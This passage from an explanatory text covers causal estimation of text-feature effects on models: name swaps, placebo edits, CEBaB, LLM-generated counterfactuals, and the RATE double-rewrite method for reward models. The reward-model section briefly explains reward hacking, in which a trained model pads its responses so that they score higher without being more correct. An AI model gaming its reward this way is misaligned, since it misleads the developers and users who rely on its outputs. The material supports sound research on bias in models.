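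Imai and Nakamura compared the methods on 5,291 ratings that voters gave to politicians' biographies, on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 362 of the ratings were of biographies that mentioned military service. The estimated effect of mentioning it was +4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6) with their own method and an implausible +45.7 with Gui and Veitch's. All the propensity scores from Gui and Veitch's method were below 0.01 or above 0.99, a sign that overlap had failed. The true effect is unknown, and Imai and Nakamura were testing their own method, but it also did better in a simulation with known effects. In another simulation, the feature and the confounder were topics with mostly the same keywords, and every method did badly. When two properties of a text almost always occur together, no adjustment can separate their effects, and the remaining option is to write texts that have one property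 without the other.

### Race and sex as treatments

Even a perfect edit may not amount to a change of race or sex. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2025), Wasow and Sen add that almost everything about a person comes after the "assignment" of race, so there is little to hold fixed, and that racial categories are unstable.

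One response is to choose a treatment that an experimenter can change. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) replaces a person's race with the decision-maker's perception of it as the treatment. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) describes race as a collection of elements, some of which can vary on their own. A researcher can then expose people to a racial cue, or compare members of one group who differ in a single element.

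In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the whole approach misunderstands race. On this view, race is a social status built up over centuries of practices such as slavery and segregation, and it shapes how people interpret a person's other traits, so two candidates who differ "only in race" are not otherwise identical. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the argument to causal graphs. An arrow from sex to choice of university department implies that one could remove the arrow without changing what sex is. They compare this with asking for the effect of being Catholic apart from belief in papal infallibility. If that belief is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, it is not an effect of Catholicism, and holding it fixed changes what "Catholic" means. They argue that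 the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in society. Some Catholics do reject papal infallibility, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can vary such a feature for an individual, but they object to reading the result as the effect of the category by itself.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's change a signal of race, not race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from birth records, then surveyed people and left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which respondents did not reliably identify as Black. An employer can infer something about race from a name only because names and race are correlated outside the experiment. Weinberger concedes that the test cannot establish what race is or why discrimination is wrong, but it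 can still detect that an employer treats applicants differently. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* withholds judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes are often violated for race.

Weinberger's account fits prompted models best, since a prompt contains only words about a person. The effect of swapping one name for another is well defined whichever account of race is right, but the dispute affects what a researcher may conclude from it. Names differ in how strongly they signal race. Wasow and Sen's slides show that about 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those called Jefferson, so a smaller effect for "Jefferson" may reflect a weaker signal. Names can also suggest age or class. Even if swapping names has no effect, the model could still respond to dialect, neighbourhood or college, which the experiment held fixed.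 Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection matters in practice here, because holding those things fixed excludes much of what race involves. It is more accurate to call the result "the effect of names that readers associate with Black Americans" than "the effect of race".

### Intervals and cancellation

Suppose a researcher inserts the director's name into 200 reviews. The score rises by 0.05 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the mean is 0.25/√200 ≈ 0.018, and the 95% interval is

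0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.018 ≈ 0.015 to 0.085

If the researcher repeated the experiment many times with new reviews, about 95% of such intervals would contain the population's ATE. This one excludes zero, so chance in the selection of reviews is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The interval does not account for off-target changes, which shift the estimate and the interval together.

Pairing narrows the interval because it cancels differences between reviews. If the researcher had instead used 200 reviews with the name and 200 different ones without it, and scores had a standard deviation of 0.30 in each group, the interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.11. Reusing reviews widens the interval. Putting four different names into each of 50 reviews also yields 200 pairs, but if the effect depends only on the review, they carry no more information than 50 pairs, and the correct interval is about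 −0.02 to 0.12. To avoid reporting an interval that is too narrow, the researcher should average the four differences for each review and analyze the 50 averages.

The interval can be narrow and around zero even when the name changes every score, because opposite effects cancel in an average. If the name raised half the scores by 0.20 and lowered the other half by 0.20, the ATE would be zero, and 200 pairs would give an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.03. If the outcome is a probability, a plot of the 200 differences would reveal the problem by showing two clusters, at −0.20 and 0.20.

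Such a pattern is not visible in single sampled answers, because the difference between two yes-or-no answers can only be −1, 0 or 1, and much of it is chance. One sampled answer per version is still enough to estimate an average effect with more texts. For the original film reviews, with half of them favourable, an interval as narrow as the one above would require about 1,000 pairs. Estimating the effect on a particular review requires many answers to each of its two versions.

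### Repeated sampling and placebo edits

Many audits report a *flip rate*, the share of texts for which an edit changes the model's answer. It counts changes in both directions, so opposite effects do not cancel. But sampled answers also flip when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the rate of these flips the *instability floor*. They ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each with no changes, and the agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The floor varied by decision, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care up to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. It also varied across six models, from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature (how randomly the software picks tokens) to zero eliminated the disagreements in three of four models they ran themselves, but not in a model they used through a provider.

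For a yes-or-no answer, the floor has a simple formula. If the model says yes with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If an edit changes the probability from p₀ to p₁, the expected flip rate is

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½[2p₀(1 − p₀) + 2p₁(1 − p₁)] + (p₁ − p₀)²

The flip rate is thus the average of the two floors plus the square of the effect. An effect of 0.10 adds only 0.01, so a flip rate close to that average is poor evidence that an edit has no effect.

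In the film reviews, where the name adds 0.05 to a score of 0.80 or 0.20, running an unedited review twice changes the sampled verdict 32% of the time. Inserting the name changes it 29% of the time for favourable reviews and 35% for unfavourable ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is also 32%, so the flip rate does not reveal the effect. Counting the changes in each direction separately recovers it, since 18.5% of verdicts change to favourable and 13.5% to unfavourable, and the difference is the ATE of 0.05. McNemar's test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, checks whether such a gap could be due to chance, but it can still miss effects that cancel across texts.

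Rerunning a prompt shows how much answers vary without any edit. Researchers can also make a *placebo edit*, which should not matter, and measure how often the answer changes anyway. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence, with the gender unchanged, changed 14.1% of the answers. In their main experiments, they made the comparison fair by having a language model write paraphrases that changed about the same fraction of tokens as the edit under study.

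They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues that had found models sensitive to changes of gender and style in medical cases. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger change than the placebo, and about six would be expected by chance at an uncorrected 5% threshold. They also repeated a study that compared pain treatment across demographic groups. For four of the five significant differences, the placebo also produced a significant difference.

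These results weaken the claim that the models were especially sensitive to gender, but they do not show that gender had no effect. A gender swap could have the same flip rate as a paraphrase but push answers mostly one way, while paraphrases push them in various directions. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested the direction of change. When models inferred people's occupations from short biographies, swapping the gender shifted the answers in a consistent direction, and the test detected this clearly even where the shift was small.

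## Pairs edited by people, and estimates made without them

Code can swap the pronouns in a biography, but a person has to rewrite the sentence to turn a complaint about a restaurant's food into praise. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to make such edits to thousands of reviews. They measured how the edits changed models' predictions, then used the results to check methods that estimate these effects without edited texts.

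### What the crowdworkers did

The project began with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers received a review and a goal, such as making the opinion of the food negative, and rewrote the text to meet the goal while keeping everything else the same. The goals covered four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise), each of which could be positive, negative or unknown. Unknown means that the text gives no opinion on that aspect. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. One edit makes the lobster terrible, and another leaves it out. The edits brought the dataset to 15,089 texts.

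Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the one the editor was aiming for. Two texts form a counterfactual pair if they come from the same original review and their labels differ on only one aspect.

Let x_c be a text in which an aspect has the value c, x_c′ its partner with the value c′, and f the model's output. The *individual causal concept effect* (ICaCE) is

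ICaCE(x_c, x_c′) = f(x_c′) − f(x_c)

and the *causal concept effect* (CaCE) is its average over the n pairs that make the same change:

CaCE(c → c′) = (1/n) Σ [f(x_c′) − f(x_c)]

These are the individual effect and the ATE under other names, for a change from one value to another instead of from absent to present. Replacing f with the raters' stars gives the effect on the label. Abraham and colleagues report both effects, using BERT, a small classifier that they trained to predict the stars. For a change from negative to positive, the effects in stars are:

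| Aspect | Effect on raters | Effect on BERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | +0.06 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | +0.44 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | +0.34 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | +0.03 |

If the raters' stars are the right target, the last column measures BERT's bias. BERT gave food and noise about the same weight as the raters did, but its rating changed 45% more than theirs for service and 37% more for ambiance. Perhaps good service tends to go with good food, and BERT learned to use it as evidence of how good the rest of the meal was. Abraham and colleagues describe the figures more favourably, as intuitive and well aligned with the raters' effects. That is fair for the ranking, since food has the largest effect and noise the smallest in both columns.

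Edits that remove an opinion instead of reversing it weaken the evidence of over-reliance. When service went from negative to unknown, raters added 0.91 stars and BERT added 0.89. When it went from positive to unknown, raters subtracted 0.53 and BERT subtracted 0.45. For food, BERT's ratings changed clearly less than the raters' in both cases (1.00 against 1.37, and 0.82 against 1.02).

The raters' averages are also inconsistent with each other. If every review existed in all three versions, the step from negative to positive would equal the step from negative to unknown plus the step from unknown to positive. For service, those two steps sum to 0.91 + 0.53 = 1.44, but the reported step from negative to positive is 0.98, so the averages must come from different mixes of reviews. They also pool the whole dataset, including the part that BERT's training texts came from, so the two columns of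 the table may not cover the same reviews. BERT may well rely too much on service, but some of the gap could come from the choice of reviews. Computing both effects on the same pairs would resolve this.

People make off-target changes too. In one pair, the version with negative ambiance reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the one with unknown ambiance reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Raters gave the first one star and the second five. This difference is recorded as an effect of ambiance, though the edit reversed the writer's whole verdict. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal. Their ratings were usually within one star of each other, but the average effect of service is also about one star. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and averaging over hundreds of pairs gives a much steadier estimate.

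### Estimators that need no edited pairs

Most text collections contain no edited versions, so researchers have to estimate f(x_c′) from existing texts. The invented film reviews, where the director's name has a true effect of 0.05, are useful for comparing estimation methods.

The *difference in conditional means* gives 0.41 for the name, as before, and assigns the same effect to every text.

An *S-learner* is a regression that predicts the model's output from labelled concepts. To estimate a concept's effect, the researcher changes its label for a given text and takes the difference between the predictions before and after the change. With the name and the verdict as inputs, the regression recovers the scoring rule and gives an effect of 0.05. This is a form of back-door adjustment, so without labels for the verdict the estimate would be 0.41 again.

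*Matching* uses a real text in place of the missing edit. For a review with rude service and good food, the researcher finds another customer's review with friendly service and the same labels for everything else, runs the model on both, and subtracts one prediction from the other. For the film reviews, matching also gives 0.05.

*Concept removal* changes the model's internal representation and leaves the text alone. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Joshi and colleagues later used to delete "!!" and word overlap. It takes the list of numbers h that represents a text and trains a linear classifier, with weights w, to detect the concept. It then removes the part of h that points in the direction of w:

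h ← h − (w · h / w · w) w

A new classifier can usually still predict the concept, so the procedure repeats until no linear classifier can predict it better than chance. The estimated effect is the change in the model's output when the altered numbers replace the original ones.

INLP does not control for confounders, so it can delete them along with the feature. Suppose that, in the film-review example, h holds two numbers, one for the name and one for the verdict. The first round deletes the name. A classifier can still use the verdict to predict with 80% accuracy whether a review contained the name, so the next round deletes the verdict too. Every review now gets the same score. If that score is the overall mean of 0.525, removing the name appears to lower the scores of reviews that contain it by 0.205 on average, when the true figure is 0.05.

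In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) try to avoid this by retraining the language model. One training task penalises the model if a classifier can read the concept from its representation, and another trains it to keep information about a chosen confounder. The researcher then trains a new classifier on the new representation and compares its output with the original's. The difference can include the effects of anything else that changed during retraining. Both removal methods can also only estimate the effect of changing a stated opinion to "unknown", because they delete the opinion without replacing it with the opposite one.

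### How the estimators compared

Abraham and colleagues scored each method by the distance between its estimate for a text and the effect measured with the human edit. Both are lists of five changes in probability, one for each star rating. The overall distance takes in direction and size together. The direction error ignores size and is 0 for lists that point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones. The size error ignores direction. The results for BERT were as follows, with lower numbers better:

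| Method | Overall distance | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Difference in means | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Matching, which the researchers included only as a simple baseline, was clearly best on size and nearly best on direction. The S-learner had the lowest overall distance for all four classifiers when the task had five possible star ratings. When the task was only to tell positive reviews from negative ones, matching was clearly best, with an overall distance of 0.19 for BERT against 0.31 for the S-learner.

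Matching probably does well because it runs the model under study on a real text. An S-learner can represent only simple combinations of labels, and CausaLM replaces the model with a different one. Abraham and colleagues also suspect that staying close to the original model matters. Matching also has better information than the removal methods because it uses the direction of the change and the labels of the other aspects, and they use neither.

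Matching gives noisy estimates. The matched review describes another meal at another restaurant, so it differs in length, tone and other ways that the four labels don't capture. The estimate for a single text can therefore be far off, which may be why the smoother S-learner had the lower overall distance. Much of this noise would cancel in an ATE. But the researchers scored the methods only on individual texts, so the ranking may not hold for the averages that audits of bias usually report.

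### Generated edits and learned matches

By 2023, language models could write the edits themselves. Gat, Calderon and colleagues compared such edits with a better form of matching in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023). They wanted methods that work for any model without extra training, which rules out the approach of *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022). That approach trains a separate network to imitate each model's answers to both original and edited texts.

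To generate edits, they told ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and hold the confounding aspects fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller model, on the human-written pairs. For matching, they trained a network to turn each review into a list of numbers so that good matches have similar lists. The training pulls a review towards correct edits of it and towards real reviews with the right labels. It pushes the review away from edits that changed the wrong aspect and from reviews with the wrong labels. The estimated effect is the average over the K most similar reviews m₁, …, m_K that have the desired value:

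effect(x) = (1/K) Σ f(m_k) − f(x)

The test covered 24 changes, since each of the four aspects can move between its three values in six ways. Three of the five models were small classifiers trained on the reviews. The other two were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, from 2023, which rated the reviews from a prompt alone. The table gives the error averaged over all five models and all three distances:

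| Method | One edit or match | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by the trained T5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated edits had far lower errors than any form of matching, including for the prompted models. For the larger Llama 2, the overall distance was 0.33 for ChatGPT's edits with examples and 0.59 for learned matching. Averaging reduced the error of every method, as expected if noise causes much of it. An average over ten random reviews had a lower error than a single review matched on its labels.

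Learned matching seems to be limited mainly by the supply of texts. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written edits to the pool of candidates, the method's error with a single match fell to 0.09. Ordinary collections don't contain such close matches. Matching is still up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits, which matters for anyone who needs estimates for millions of texts.

Gat and colleagues call a method *order-faithful* if it ranks one effect above another exactly when the first is truly larger. They also prove that approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful if the model's average prediction on them equals its average prediction on the true counterfactuals. Off-target changes can break that assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that edits written by ChatGPT will rank effects correctly. A method that uses only the observed data can fail to be order-faithful, because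 an unobserved confounder can reverse the true order without changing the method's output.

### References computed from equations

These results may be flawed because people wrote the reference edits. Language models and crowdworkers both tend to change a few words and leave the rest, so their edits could agree and still be wrong about the concept's effect. Gat and colleagues found the same ranking on a set of tweets (0.39 for generated edits, 0.59 for learned matching), but that test does not remove the doubt because GPT-4 wrote the references.

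*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses equations and GPT-4o instead of human editors. Its three datasets contain interviews with nurses, posts about symptoms and personal statements by job applicants. For each dataset, equations compute the value of every concept from its causes plus random noise, and GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a template and some invented facts about the author. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept and recompute everything that depends on it, keeping the noise, template and facts the same. GPT-4o then writes the text again.

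On this benchmark the ranking is reversed. Averaged over five models, the error was 0.34 for matching with a network trained on the task, 0.45 for matching on labels and 0.55 for edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro. When GPT-4o was the model studied, the errors were 0.48, 0.53 and 0.58. Estimates from Gemini's edits put pairs of effects in the right order only 49% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 74% for the best matching method. LEACE, a successor to INLP that removes all linear traces of a concept in one step, had the highest error, 0.65, though the researchers could apply it only to the symptom posts and to models whose internals they could alter.

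Toker and colleagues conclude that tests against human edits measure how well a model imitates human editing. That goes too far, because a model's response to a human edit is a real effect of that edit. The two benchmarks partly measure different effects. In the equations for nurses, gender helps to determine the department:

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise)

with the result kept between 0 and 3. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves her from psychiatric care to intensive care. The reference therefore includes what gender does through the department, a mediator, whereas the crowdworkers had orders to hold everything else constant. A researcher who wants the effect of a name or a pronoun with the rest of the text fixed is better served by the crowdworkers' kind of edit.

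However, mediators may not explain the whole reversal. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for Gemini on the job applications. They recommend the one that lets mediators vary, but its average error (0.57) was slightly higher than with the prompt that fixes every other concept (0.54). Gemini was not given the equations, so its changes to the mediators were guesses. Matching may also have benefited from its pool of texts, which GPT-4o had written in the same way as the references.

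The equations also give an effect on the label, as the raters did for the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a model's probabilities for each edit and average the totals. Changing a nurse's gender gives 0.59 for GPT-4o, against a true effect of 1.27 on the risk of violence at work, and changing race gives 0.72, against 0.48. GPT-4o answered from a prompt and could not have learned the invented equations, so these gaps are not evidence of bias. Random variation between texts also raises the totals, because absolute changes never cancel out.

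The researchers attribute the low figures for race, gender and age in prompted models to training that discourages the use of such traits. That may be right, but a patient's general weakness affected GPT-4o's predictions about as little (0.22) as an applicant's gender did (0.21), and developers would have no reason to train a model to ignore a symptom.

### Concept effects in prompted models

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured concept effects in GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check whether the models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. GPT-4o rewrote 30 questions from a test of social bias, removing one concept at a time or swapping it between the two people in the question. Each model answered every version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the edited question x′ and to the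 original x, averaged over the edits:

effect = average over x′ of Σ_y P(y | x′) · log[P(y | x′) / P(y | x)]

A concept's effect is zero if the edits leave the probabilities of the answers unchanged, and positive otherwise. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each probability, so the researchers fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind have effects of similar size. This reduces noise but can underestimate unusually large effects.

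Because the measure has no sign, a large effect does not necessarily mean prejudice. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who help with a bake sale, and asks who is incompetent. The effect of their wealth was 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.03 for Claude. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" when the question mentioned wealth, but often chose the man who asked for help when the question left wealth out. Much of its effect therefore reflects greater caution when wealth is mentioned. GPT-3.5 had a smaller effect but showed clearer bias, because it was more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help when the question called him rich. Averaging the signed changes in the probability of each answer would have distinguished caution from bias.

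All the methods so far need someone to list the concepts, and most also need a causal graph. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) get both from the model under study, and they tested this with Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The model proposes concepts, labels each text and then writes a chain of edits, each meant to change one concept in the previous text. An edit is accepted only if the model detects a change in the intended concept and in at most one or two others. If an edit fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. An algorithm then uses the accepted texts to infer which concepts influence one another and which influence the answer.

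The result is a graph without effect sizes, and there is no true graph to compare it with. Off-target changes can build up, because each chain runs for eleven rounds and the acceptance rule allows each edit to alter one or two concepts besides the intended one. Changes to anything the model did not list as a concept go unchecked, because only the model that writes the edits evaluates them.

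## Pairs rewritten by a language model, and how their errors are corrected

Paying people to edit texts, as Abraham and colleagues did for their restaurant reviews, is slow and expensive. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews, and then rewrite the results, for about $60. But a language model also changes things it wasn't asked to change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal textual counterfactuals intractable and uses rewrites as approximations. Reber and colleagues instead try to remove the error, with a method they call RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators).

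### Reward models

They developed RATE for reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. Developers make one by showing a language model pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response people preferred, and adjusting its weights until the preferred ones get higher numbers. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in reward R into a probability of preference:

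P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If padding an answer adds 0.5 to its reward, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the padded version 62% of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If padding raises the score, the trained model will pad its answers, even if the people who supplied the preferences never wanted longer ones. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and *BiasReducer* (2026) describes the outcome as responses that score higher but are not more correct. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses and to filter training data, so a bias can reach users in several ways. RATE does not address how strongly a given bias changes the trained model.

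### What a rewriter changes besides the attribute

For sentiment, Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short instruction to make the response positive or negative and "change *nothing* else". The wording of the instruction defines the treatment. If it asks only for a "more helpful" response, the rewriter must decide what helpfulness is, unless the instruction specifies one version of it, as in "more helpful, providing additional relevant information".

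GPT-4o made changes it was not asked to make. When told only to change the first letter of a review from a vowel to a consonant, it corrected the spelling in "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". This is probably because a language model writes the whole text again, token by token, rather than editing it in place, and "was" is far more probable than "wsa" after "It". The same tendency smooths the tone and tidies the formatting. GPT-4o often answered questions instead of rewriting them, so Reber and colleagues had to add an instruction against that. It also struggled with texts that had no sentiment to reverse. Two rewrites turned a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size into one about folding them to "annoyingly the same size".

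### The bias from rewriting once

Let R(x) be the reward for text x, with the prompt held fixed. Let x(t) be the perfect counterfactual, in which the feature T has the value t and nothing else has changed, and let Re(x, t) be the rewrite that the language model actually produces. The rewriting error is

ε_t = R(Re(x, t)) − R(x(t))

Nobody can compute it for a single text, because x(t) does not exist. But its effect on the estimate is easy to derive. If a text has the feature, comparing it with its rewrite gives

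R(x) − R(Re(x, 0)) = [R(x(1)) − R(x(0))] − ε₀

and if it lacks the feature,

R(Re(x, 1)) − R(x) = [R(x(1)) − R(x(0))] + ε₁

A rewriter that improves every text therefore makes the effect on the treated (ATT) look too small and the effect on the untreated (ATU) too large. With a share π of texts that have the feature, the error in the average treatment effect is

(1 − π) · (mean of ε₁) − π · (mean of ε₀)

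Half of the invented film reviews name the director, which adds 0.05 to the score. If a rewrite also tidies the prose, and tidiness adds 0.04, the estimated ATT is 0.01 and the estimated ATU is 0.09. Their average, 0.05, is the correct ATE, but only because the two errors are equal and opposite and the two groups are the same size. If only the reviews that name the director were originally untidy, the estimates would be 0.05 for the ATU, which is correct, 0.01 for the ATT and 0.03 for the ATE.

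### Rewriting twice

RATE compares two rewrites with each other and never uses the score of the original:

1. Label each text as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Have the language model rewrite the text to the opposite value.
3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract, always taking the version with the feature minus the version without it.
5. Average the differences within each group, then combine the groups.

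With n₁ texts that have the feature, n₀ that lack it, and n in total, the estimators are

ATT = (1/n₁) Σ [R(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − R(Re(x, 0))], over texts with T = 1

ATU = (1/n₀) Σ [R(Re(x, 1)) − R(Re(Re(x, 1), 0))], over texts with T = 0

ATE = (n₁/n) · ATT + (n₀/n) · ATU

The single-rewrite estimator has the same form but uses R(x) instead of the reward for the second rewrite. The naive estimator is the difference in means between the original texts.

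In the film reviews, an untidy favourable review that names the director scores 0.85. A rewrite that removes the name also tidies the prose, and scores 0.84. A second rewrite restores the name and scores 0.89, which is higher than the original because the prose is still tidy. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.05, the correct effect of the name.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. Z stands for the properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and V for those it may change, such as spelling.

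**The errors do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** V follows the same distribution after any rewrite, whether the rewriter added the feature or removed it.

The reward is a sum, R = g(T, Z) + h(V), so an error such as a typo changes the reward by the same amount with or without the feature.

Write V′ for the state of V after the first rewrite and V″ for its state after the second. For a text that has the feature, the expected difference is then

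g(1, Z) + E[h(V″)] − g(0, Z) − E[h(V′)] = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)

The two averages of h are equal, so they cancel, leaving the effect of the feature. The same argument applies to texts that lack the feature. The estimates are also consistent, meaning they approach the true values as the number of texts grows. Reber and colleagues present these conditions only as sufficient, to show that imperfect rewrites can in principle give a correct answer.

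### When the errors do not cancel

Suppose that, besides tidying, the rewriter adds a compliment whenever it inserts the director's name ("the brilliant ...") and drops the compliment when it removes the name. If the compliment raises the prediction by 0.03, an original favourable review without the name goes from 0.80 to 0.92 when the name is added, then to 0.84 when it is removed. RATE's estimate is 0.08 for every review in either group. The effect of tidying cancels, but the effect of the compliment remains because the rewriter adds and removes it with the name. A single rewrite would have given 0.01 for reviews with the name and 0.12 for the others, an average of 0.065, which is closer to the true effect only by luck.

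An error that grows with each rewrite causes a milder problem. If the second rewrite adds a further 0.01 of polish, the estimated ATT is 0.06 and the estimated ATU is 0.04, but the estimated ATE is still correct when the groups are the same size.

Additivity fails if tidiness adds 0.04 to the scores of reviews with the name but only 0.01 to those of reviews without it. RATE's estimate is then 0.08, which is the correct effect of the name in tidy reviews but not in the reviews as people wrote them. Effects on probabilities can't be additive across the whole scale because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1, so the assumption fits the open-ended scores of many reward models better than the film example.

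Reber and colleagues print samples of their rewrites with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM, and some of them show the same problems in real text:

| Response and attribute | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why people shake their limbs after stretching (short, long, short) | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
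| What a criminal justice degree offers (positive, negative, positive) | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | +0.068 | +0.070 |
| Treatments for anxiety (helpful, unhelpful, helpful) | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |

In the stretching example, the two short versions differ by 0.024, which is the gain from being rewritten. Correcting for this gain reverses the sign of the estimated effect of length.

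The degree example resembles the invented compliment. To make the response negative, GPT-4o changed what the degree enables graduates to do into what they are "unable" to do. The second rewrite reversed this change in meaning along with the change in sentiment. Both estimates therefore attribute the whole loss of reward to sentiment, though much of it may be a penalty for saying something false or useless.

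The anxiety example fails for another reason. The unhelpful version read "There are pills and talking", and the second rewrite could not recover the information that the first had deleted, so GPT-4o asked for more details. Of the seven helpful responses in that random sample, three scored lower after the second rewrite than in their unhelpful version. Seven texts are weak evidence about the average, but they suggest that rewriting twice is risky when removing an attribute also removes content.

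### Tests with a known answer

To check RATE against a known effect, Reber and colleagues scrambled the spelling of some words in film reviews, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. They then estimated how starting with a vowel affects the score from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model. This effect should be near zero. One review, containing "favorite stasr", scored −7.6 before rewriting, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. Comparing the review with its first rewrite gives an effect of −2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words grew, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

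The second test was the experiment with length and a sentiment classifier described earlier. The estimate from a single rewrite was close to zero but drifted downwards as more of the long reviews were positive, while RATE's estimate did not drift. The third test used 5,148 rated responses from the HelpSteer dataset. Reber and colleagues strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the sample. The true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM was unknown, but it should have stayed constant. The naive estimate rose, while the estimates from both kinds of rewriting were much steadier, RATE's more so than the single rewrite's.

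These tests are convincing for rewriting errors such as fixing typos, which are the same in both directions and so satisfy the first assumption almost by design. None of the tests includes an error that depends on whether the attribute is present.

### Length bias in reward models

The difference in means gave a much larger effect of length on leading reward models than rewriting did, so Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared FsfairX with a model that the company NCSOFT had designed to remove several of FsfairX's biases, including length. According to RATE's estimates, length bias had fallen less than it seemed, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

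Later work supports the warning about correlations but not the idea that the bias is mostly an illusion. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to exaggerate one feature of a response at a time, and asked people to judge some of the same pairs, so that a feature's effect on the label could be compared with its effect on the prediction. Models preferred the more verbose version in 60.1% of pairs, and across five features their choice contradicted the human majority 39.4% of the time. The comparison with people changes the ranking of the biases. Models preferred responses formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs, but reward models disagreed with people least often about lists (in about 15% of pairs), because people liked them too. For vague responses and for jargon, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

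Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that the direction of the length bias now depends on the model. For each school maths problem, they had Llama-3.1-8B write a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. An older model based on DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from wrong answers at normal lengths, but it often chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred the short wrong answer to the padded correct one.

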